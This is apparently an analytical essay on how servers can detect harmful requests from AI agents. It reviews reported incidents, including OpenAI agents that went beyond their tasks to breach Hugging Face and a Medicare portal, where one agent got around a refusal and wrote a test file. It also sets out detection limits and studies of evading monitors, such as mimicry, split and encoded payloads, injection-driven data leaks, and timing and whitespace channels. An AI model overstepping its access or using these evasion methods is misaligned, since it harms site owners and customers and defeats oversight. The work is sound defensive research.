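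| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company |
| 21 July | | Discloses its agents' role |

The two companies made the connection by comparing records. Besides the credentials, Hugging Face's investigators had found the hostname of an OpenAI server and an account the agents had used at a third company. It is unclear when the investigators found the hostname or whether they recognised it as OpenAI's. Signed requests could have identified the operator sooner, but agents that have escaped their operator's control can't be relied on to sign them.

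METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis in August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July and that they focused on how the agents collaborated. Most of the evidence about what Hugging Face detected therefore comes from Hugging Face itself.

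A score that combined alerts from different systems would probably have helped. Scoring each action separately would have been less useful. If an alert is only 1.5 times as common during a break-in as on an ordinary day, one alert is very weak evidence, but ten independent ones multiply the odds of a break-in by about 58. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian-links, quotes the company as saying that defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals, and that thousands of failed attempts obscured the path that worked.

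No one seems to have published how often a combined score would have raised a false alarm on an ordinary weekend, so we can't tell whether staff would have trusted the alarm enough to act on it.

The investigation also produced false alarms on other companies' servers. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

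### The Medicare statistics portal

A few weeks earlier, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened public and non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government confirmed this access. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about health data and government spending, so this agent also went beyond its task. Officials don't believe it reached any personal medical information.

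OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed account of that period, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Its timeline places the access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The next event it lists is OpenAI's own discovery of the incident, by 12 August, followed by OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

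The timeline contains no sign that the portal's own monitoring had noticed the break-in. When Services Australia read the email, its security team first had to check whether the flaw OpenAI described was real, and confirmed it on 15 September. The team would probably not have needed to check if it had already investigated the break-in. A security tool may still have recorded an alert in June that nobody followed up, as happened at Hugging Face, but there is no public evidence of one.

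The agency also seems to have learned from OpenAI that the visitor was an AI agent. The agent didn't use a private account or password, so the portal had no customer history to compare it with and nobody to ask for confirmation.

The server had other possible evidence. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, it had refused the agent's request before the agent found a way around the restriction. A refusal alone is weak evidence, but OpenAI also said in its email that the agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back. Visitors to a statistics website rarely have a legitimate reason to create files there, so an alert for unexpected new files might have caught this with few false alarms.

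Another government body may also have had evidence of the agent's behaviour, since Information Age reports that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If the two organisations had shared records of refused requests, the Medicare portal could have treated the agent's requests as more suspicious from the start. That would have required something to link the visits, such as a common source address, but the published accounts don't mention any such link.

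The evidence doesn't show that a risk score would have prevented the access. If the timeline is right, the agent needed an hour at most, so the score would have had to trigger an automatic block. An alert that staff read the next morning could still have saved most of the 84 days. Fixing the flaw beforehand would have been better than either a block or an alert.

The agency's handling of OpenAI's email suggests that an alert might have waited even longer. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but OpenAI wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity, on 15 September. The agency didn't contact OpenAI for details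 until 22 September.

### Amazon and Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse on 20 September, twelve days after it became available. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) was the first report of the block. Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse off its site, and TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports that Meta refused. After the block, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon got a page saying that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use.

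Besides its complaints about identification and stored credentials, Amazon said that Meta hadn't told it Muse would visit. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) confirms that Muse would have been hard to recognise by name. In its robots.txt file, Amazon asks 99 named agents to stay away from the whole site, but Meta lists no agent name for Muse. Meta had said at launch that Muse's browsing would appear as the user's own activity.

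Yet Amazon recognised Muse well enough to show it a different page, though it hasn't explained how. The source addresses and the uniformity of Muse's cloud machines are plausible clues, as they were for some cloud agents in the Fayolle study. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* mentions that Muse can pay with single-use cards from Stripe's Link service, which could be another clue at checkout. Amazon also hasn't said how many Muse sessions it missed or how many human shoppers it blocked by mistake.

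Amazon has not published an example of a harmful order from Muse or the evidence for its claim about credentials. Meta says that each user's credentials stay in that user's virtual machine and that the model works with stand-ins for them, but the early coverage included no independent check of this. Amazon describes the danger of a leak that would give a thief working credentials, but it could not tell from an ordinary Muse order whether one had occurred.

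Amazon objected to an undisclosed third party in its customers' accounts, whatever that party bought, so a harm score might well have let through most of the Muse orders Amazon wanted to block. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep such agents out. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026) notes that Amazon has its own shopping assistant and earned more than $68 billion in 2025 from advertising, which depends on people looking at its pages. Shopify, by contrast, confirmed at about the same time that Muse would be able to complete purchases through its platform.

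Amazon may have addressed its notice to shoppers for legal reasons. In August, a US appeals court threw out an order Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose Comet browser also shops for people. The court held that, under federal anti-hacking law, the person using Comet was the one visiting Amazon. Comet runs on the shopper's computer, and the court did not decide what would happen if the AI company controlled the agent's access. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so a court might treat it differently, but Amazon could enforce its Conditions of Use against its customers without settling that question.

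Meta has since said it is developing Poppy, a protocol for telling companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. Unless those messages are signed, they will only be self-reports.

### The banks

The banks acted in October. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) lists four of them:

| Bank | Date | Rule for outside agents | What the bank allows |
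|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | May not log in with a customer's credentials or act in the account | Read-only data through services such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | 16 October | Blocks unauthorised agents | A connection for reading information, still in development |
| Citigroup | 16 October | May not log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through approved services |
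| Wells Fargo | 24 November | No outright block, but the bank may end an agent's access | Agent use at the customer's own risk |

The dates are announcement dates, except for Wells Fargo's, 24 November, which is when its new terms take effect. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that a JPMorgan spokeswoman told CNBC the bank doesn't let third parties log in with customers' credentials because doing so isn't safe.

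Reports disagree about whether banks can recognise these agents. National Law Review says that a bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent with a customer's password from the customer. But Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by such agents. Schwab's chief executive said his firm was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

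The first claim is true of the password check and the account's permissions, which are the same for both. It is too strong if it also covers source addresses, browser data and behaviour, because Schwab evidently recognises some agents. But Schwab's count includes only the agents it caught, and the banks haven't said which signals they use.

Axios also reported that some agents had phoned bank call centres. A bank that takes such a call has no TLS handshake, browser data or pointer movements to examine. It has to rely on the caller's number, voice and answers to security questions, and the customer may have given the agent the answers.

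There is little evidence so far of the harm the banks want to prevent. Axios's sources said some agents appeared to go beyond their users' instructions, but a bank would normally have to ask the customer to confirm that. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents even though a spokesperson said it hadn't observed any rogue ones. Like Amazon, the banks may also have a commercial motive, because agents could move customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest. One estimate put the potential cost to banks at $47 billion a year.

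None of this shows whether a risk score would have worked better than a block. To find out, a bank would need to know how many of the agents' transactions customers regretted, and how many its existing fraud checks would have stopped anyway. Read-only connections should make this comparison easier, because the bank can give each agent its own credential and record the agent's activity separately from the customer's.

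The new contracts could weaken the incentive to do this. Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. If courts uphold these terms, an unwanted transfer will cost the bank less and the customer more. A bank that sets its thresholds by its own expected losses would let riskier transfers through without a check.

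## Which attacks can no server-side score detect?

Suppose a planted review persuades a customer's agent to buy one seller's shoes instead of another's, at a normal price, for delivery to her home. The shop receives the same request as if she had chosen those shoes herself. Any score based on that request is the same for both orders, so the shop can't flag the manipulated order without also flagging the genuine one.

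Most harmful requests differ at least slightly from harmless ones. The size of that difference in the data the shop records limits how well any score can tell them apart.

### The limit on detection

Total variation distance measures this difference. It is the largest gap, across all sets of possible observations, between the probability that a harmful request produces an observation in the set and the probability that a harmless request does. An observation is everything the shop has recorded by the time it decides, including the account's history. The distance is 0 if both kinds of request produce each observation with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same observation.

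For a single yes-or-no signal, the distance is the difference between two rates. If 80% of harmful orders and 10% of harmless ones go to a new address, the distance is 0.7. Recording more signals can increase the distance but never reduce it.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove that for any detector:

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + total variation distance

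The limit follows from the definition. A detector flags some set of observations. Its true-positive rate is the probability that a harmful request falls in that set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that a harmless one does. The gap between these rates is one of the gaps that the definition compares, so it can't be bigger than the largest. A detector that makes some decisions at random can't beat the limit either, because its results are an average over several such sets. The rule isn't specific to AI agents, and *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) attributes it to earlier work on statistical testing.

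If the distance is 0.05 and the shop accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, its detector can catch at most 6% of harmful requests. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, the shop would catch at most six and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The detector in that example caught 99% of harmful requests at the same false-positive rate, which is possible only if the distance is at least 0.98.

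The distance d also limits ROC-AUC to at most ½ + d − d²/2. At a distance of 0.05, the limit is 0.549, barely better than the 0.5 that guessing scores. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies this formula to detectors of machine-written text and constructs a case in which a detector reaches the limit exactly.

An alarm can still be useful when the distance is small. Suppose 5% of attackers leave a tool's name in a header, no honest caller ever sends that name, and the other attackers' requests look just like honest ones. The distance is then 0.05, and a rule that looks for the name catches 5% of attacks with no false alarms, but no score can detect the other 95%.

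### Attackers can reduce the distance

An attacker who knows roughly how a detector works can change his behaviour to look more normal. Wagner and Soto called this a mimicry attack in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002). They studied pH, a detector that monitors a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. pH learns which sequences of six calls occur in normal use and responds to unfamiliar ones.

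Wagner and Soto compare two sets of call sequences: those the detector accepts and those that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap. They first tested a published attack on a file server, which the detector pH caught, and their search program found no overlap. They then changed the attack to leave out calls that the server never normally makes and to do a different kind of damage. This time the program found a sequence that pH would accept completely. Eight of its calls did the harm, and more than 120 others were padding.

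The experiment shows that mimicry is possible, but it covered only one attack, one program and one detector, and it didn't include running the finished attack against a protected machine. How often mimicry would succeed is therefore still unknown from this work.

pH recorded the names of system calls and ignored their arguments, such as which file a program opened. Wagner and Soto recommend recording the arguments, and also which calls fail. In the shop, this would mean logging the new address itself as well as the fact that an address changed. Extra evidence makes mimicry harder, but Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, point out that it is less clear how much it restricts an intruder.

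An attacker also has to imitate what the specific detector measures. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) repeats a known attack that imitates the overall pattern of activity on a computer. The attack failed against a detector that examines individual items and the connections between them. But it was designed for detectors that examine the whole pattern, so the test is weak evidence of how this detector would perform against an attacker who prepares for it.

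A hijacked agent may not need to disguise a harmful order, because the order can be an ordinary one. Wagner and Soto, by contrast, had to hide an abnormal sequence among normal calls.

### Seven kinds of attack

In the table, a failure is total if harmful and harmless requests look the same to the shop, so no score can do better than guessing. It is partial if the shop can still see some difference between them.

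| Attack | How far scoring fails | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent makes an ordinary, permitted request | Total if the attacker needs nothing unusual; otherwise partial | Narrow permissions; confirmation of the exact action |
| The first request does all the harm | Usually partial | Delay and reversal; low limits for new callers |
| Harmless requests to different servers add up to harm | Can be total for each server; partial if they share records | Sharing between servers; checks by the agent's host |
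| Slow activity spread over many identities | Partial | Linking accounts; limits on what they have in common |
| An agent works inside the customer's own browser session | Partial for recognising the agent; can be total for recognising harm | A separate login for agents; confirmation on another device |
| Someone misuses data after a legitimate read | Total if the read itself is normal | Releasing less data; permission for later disclosures |
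| False data is already in the shop's records | Partial when the attacker adds it; can be total later | Confirming data before relying on it |

### An ordinary request from a hijacked agent

How far scoring fails here depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who wants the shoes has to have them sent somewhere he can collect them, so his order will usually have an unfamiliar address. A dishonest seller only needs the sale, so the agent he hijacks can order for its usual customer, with the usual address and card, and the distance for that order is close to zero. The shop might notice a jump in the seller's sales or find the planted text on its own pages, but it wouldn't know which customers had wanted his shoes.

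The server doesn't see the customer's instruction to the agent. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026) describes a monitor on the agent's side that uses this instruction. The monitor records where each value in a tool call came from, such as the user's prompt or an email, and compares the call with earlier legitimate runs. If the call is still doubtful, a language model compares it with the user's request. On two benchmarks, the system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

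The shop could ask agents to report where each value came from, but a hijacked agent could give a false answer. Even the user's prompt might not be enough to reveal the attack. Sequeira and colleagues exclude ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices. "Buy me some running shoes" is similarly vague, and the dishonest seller's shoes would satisfy it.

Because the hijacked agent is a confused deputy, the shop can limit the damage by giving it less authority. A token that only permits orders to saved addresses stops the thief but not the seller. Asking the customer to confirm the exact order can stop both. Her phone would show the item, seller, price and address, and the shop would accept only an order that matched all four. A signed cart mandate can serve the same purpose. The customer still has to read the details, and she may approve the wrong seller if she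 has no reason to prefer another.

### When the first request does all the harm

Behavioural scores need time, and the classifiers described earlier did poorly after only a few events. An agent can buy a gift card or export a customer list with one request, before the shop has any behaviour to score.

The shop still has the request details, the connection signals and perhaps the account's history, so scoring usually fails only in part. Later, the bank may report that the card was stolen, the customer may complain, or forty other accounts may buy the same gift card. Each of these makes harmful orders easier to tell from harmless ones, but by then the attacker may have spent the money.

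The shop can use some of that evidence if it delays delivery, for example by holding a gift-card code for six hours. It can also act on later evidence by reversing an order, if the parcel is still in the warehouse or the bank transfer hasn't settled. Delay makes honest customers wait too, and someone who needs a present in ten minutes will probably shop elsewhere.

Neither measure helps with data the server has already released, because the shop can't take back a copy. It can instead limit how much a new caller can read. With a limit of 20 records on the first day, the first request can expose at most 20, however wrong its score is.

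### Harmless requests that add up across servers

An agent might download a list of names from one service and send messages through another. Either request could be routine, but together they could be the start of a fraud. If honest agents make the same requests for good reasons, neither server has the information to distinguish the fraud from honest use.

Hu and Wang tested a comparable problem inside groups of cooperating agents. They split a harmful program into pieces that passed through several agents, and the last agent reassembled them. On an external benchmark, a trained detector that examined one piece at a time recognised crude splitting with a ROC-AUC between 0.82 and 0.84. When they made each piece resemble ordinary traffic, its score fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing. A monitor that checked whether the pieces fitted together scored 1.00.

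Collecting all the pieces wasn't always enough, because the attack also encoded them. In a test of 50 attacks on one model:

| What the monitor had | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Single pieces | 0 of 50 |
| All the pieces, still encoded | 0 of 50 |
| All the pieces, with a language model guessing how to decode them | 6 of 50 |
| All the pieces and the type of encoding | 50 of 50 |

These experiments used one kind of harmful program in a controlled setting, but they suggest that companies could share their logs and still miss an attack because nobody knew which combination of requests to look for. The companies would also need a way to link requests from the same agent without sharing more personal data than necessary.

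The agent's host, the program through which it calls its tools, already has all the calls in one place, so it is a better place to run this check when the operator is honest. A hostile operator controls the host and can switch the check off.

### Slow activity under many names

An attacker with many accounts can use each one so rarely that the shop learns little about it. Suppose the distance for a single request is 0.05 and each account makes two independent requests. The distance for the pair is at most 0.10, so at a 1% false-positive rate the shop can catch at most 11% of the accounts.

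Judging many requests together gives the shop more evidence. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) derives a minimum for the combined distance of n independent samples:

combined distance ≥ 1 − 2e^(−nd²/2)

With d = 0.05, about 2,400 requests are enough to guarantee a combined distance of 0.9. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/d², so if the attacker halves d, the shop needs four times as many requests. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes the same relationship for text detection.

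An attacker with 1,000 accounts that make three requests each sends 3,000 requests. The shop could detect them as a group if it knew which accounts belonged together, but it usually has to guess. If only one request in ten in a suspected group is the attacker's, the distance drops from 0.05 to 0.005, and the number of requests needed rises from 2,400 to about 240,000. The formula also assumes that each request adds independent evidence, which isn't true of 3,000 requests from one program in one data centre.

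Scoring therefore partly fails, so the shop does better if it also limits something the accounts share. It can cap how many limited-edition shoes it ships to one address or sells in an hour. It can also require each account to have something expensive to duplicate, such as a verified payment card. If the attacker also spreads his accounts over several shops, the shops would have to share counts of suspicious addresses or cards.

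### An agent in the customer's own browser

When an agent such as Claude for Chrome works in the customer's own browser, the shop receives her usual network address, handshake and cookie. The agent's pointer movements may still reveal that it is an agent, but they wouldn't show whether it was doing harm.

The bigger difficulty is that the customer and the agent share one session. If she opens her account page and the agent then adds an address, the shop may not be able to tell which of them did what. It also can't give the agent fewer permissions than she has, because both use the same cookie.

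The shop can offer a separate login for agents, with its own limits and history. To persuade customers to use it, the shop has to make it at least as convenient as letting the agent use the customer's own session. The shop can also require approval on another device for risky actions. An "approve" button in an app on the customer's phone is safer than a code typed into the page, because the agent may be able to read the code if the customer's email or text messages are open in the same browser.

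### What happens to data after the shop sends it

Suppose a customer asks her agent to check an order, and the agent later passes her address to someone else from a machine the shop can't monitor. The shop receives the same request whether or not this happens, so the distance between the honest and malicious requests can be exactly zero.

In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of leak with four models and five MCP servers, including GitHub's and PayPal's. They also connected each agent to a server the attacker controlled, whose tool descriptions led the agent to pass on what it had read. The tools worked in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and server, and in those 18 the attack succeeded in 63% to 100% of runs.

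In 16 of the 18, the agent's task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points, so the user would often get the answer she wanted and the legitimate server would receive an ordinary call. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may resist better.

Hu and colleagues recommend that the host authorise such additional calls independently of the model. The shop can't enforce that, but it can send less data. For example, it can leave out the address and phone number when an agent only needs to know whether a parcel has left the warehouse.

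For callers that read many records, such as a company's own agents, the server can also include an invented customer whose email address it controls. If that address receives a message, somebody has leaked the list. Using a different invented customer for each caller would show which copy leaked. This helps an investigation but comes too late to prevent the leak.

### False data in the shop's own records

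A score that compares an order with past orders depends on the past orders being genuine. *MirGuard* (2025), a study of intrusion detection, distinguishes two ways an attacker can exploit this, by poisoning a detector's training data or by polluting the data it later evaluates.

If nobody disputes a fraudulent order, the shop may label it harmless and train the next version of its score on that label. An attacker can also add misleading entries to an account's history, like the thief in the earlier example who adds his address and waits until it no longer looks new. Once the false record matches what an honest customer's record would contain, no score that relies on it can distinguish the attacker from an honest customer.

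The shop has a better chance of detecting the attack when the attacker adds the data, because a new address is an unusual event that the shop can score or ask about. Until the customer has confirmed an address on another device, the shop should treat it as a self-report, however long it has been stored, and not let it lower the risk score. To avoid some false labels in its training data, the shop can wait until the period for disputing a payment has passed before it labels an order harmless, but fraud that nobody notices will still be mislabeled.

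### How much would evidence from the agent's machine add?

A company that runs its own agents can monitor the machines they run on as well as its servers. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the value of doing so in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions, including the system calls from each agent's tools and what they call application-layer evidence (the list of tools, the user's prompt and the transcript). They then tested ten detectors on one or both kinds of evidence.

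XGBoost, a standard classifier, was tested on types of attack that were absent from its training data. Its ROC-AUC was 0.703 with application-layer evidence, 0.750 with system calls and 0.850 with both. System calls helped most with an attack that quietly copied sensitive data into a log. When the training data included the types of attack being tested, the ten detectors averaged 0.586 on this attack with application-layer evidence and 0.976 with system calls.

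King and colleagues name three classes of attack that left no trace in either kind of evidence "by construction": changes to the text that a tool returns, information hidden in the timing of calls, and information hidden in blank spaces. Of their 141 malicious designs, 14 had no signature that their rules could look for. They suggest adding monitors for timing and for the content of tool output.

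The researchers' accuracy figures don't count a failure to detect these attacks as a miss. They labelled a session malicious only if a preset rule found the attack's effects in the recorded evidence. In 66 sessions, the agent used a tool containing one of the attacks that have no signature, and the researchers labelled those sessions harmless.

Wagner and Soto describe a similar blind spot. A compromised mail program could change "is" to "isn't" in every third email from a company's chief executive without making any unusual system calls. A detector that examines only system calls cannot detect this, but someone who compares the sent email with the original could. Both studies identify attacks that particular sensors cannot detect, which is a weaker claim than saying that no sensor could detect them.

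The same is true of King and colleagues' first class. Their transcripts include the tools' results, so the altered text may already be in the data, even though their rules and numerical features don't test for it. The shop has neither the transcript nor the system calls for an outside agent.

### Could a better model find hidden differences?

Harmful requests may still differ from harmless ones in ways that people haven't noticed, and a better model could find those differences. This is a reasonable hope where the limit on detection is unknown. Nobody seems to have measured the distance between harmful and harmless agent requests on a live server, and Hu and Wang didn't estimate it directly in their experiments.

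A detector's results can show only that the distance is at least a certain size. With strict thresholds, STARS caught 51.9% of dangerous prompt-injection calls and blocked 33.8% of harmless ones, so the distance in that data must be at least 0.181, the difference between the two rates. A better model might show that the distance is much larger, so a poor result never proves that it is small. Proving that requires showing that the attacker can send the same request as an honest agent, as the dishonest seller's victim does.

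A better model can approach the limit but not exceed it. The gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates is widest when the shop flags every observation that is more likely in harmful traffic than in harmless traffic, and that gap equals the total variation distance. For instance, a model might know that an address belongs to a parcel-forwarding company. This would help the shop interpret the address, but the address was already in the request. If the order has the customer's usual address and nothing else about it is unusual, extra knowledge of that kind doesn't help.

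Some hidden differences between harmful and harmless records are also artifacts of the test. On R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records, Hu and Wang trained a classifier that used only the length of each record. Its ROC-AUC was 0.940, but it fell to chance when the harmful records had the same lengths as the harmless ones. An attacker who discovered that a shop's score relied on length could match the lengths of harmless records too.

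New evidence can raise the limit. In the earlier phone-confirmation example, 80% of honest customers completed the check and 10% of harmful orders got through. Even if the orders had looked identical beforehand, the check would create a distance of at least 0.7. If the shop instead accepted the agent's own statement that the customer approved, a hijacked agent could send the same statement as an honest one, and the distance would stay at zero.
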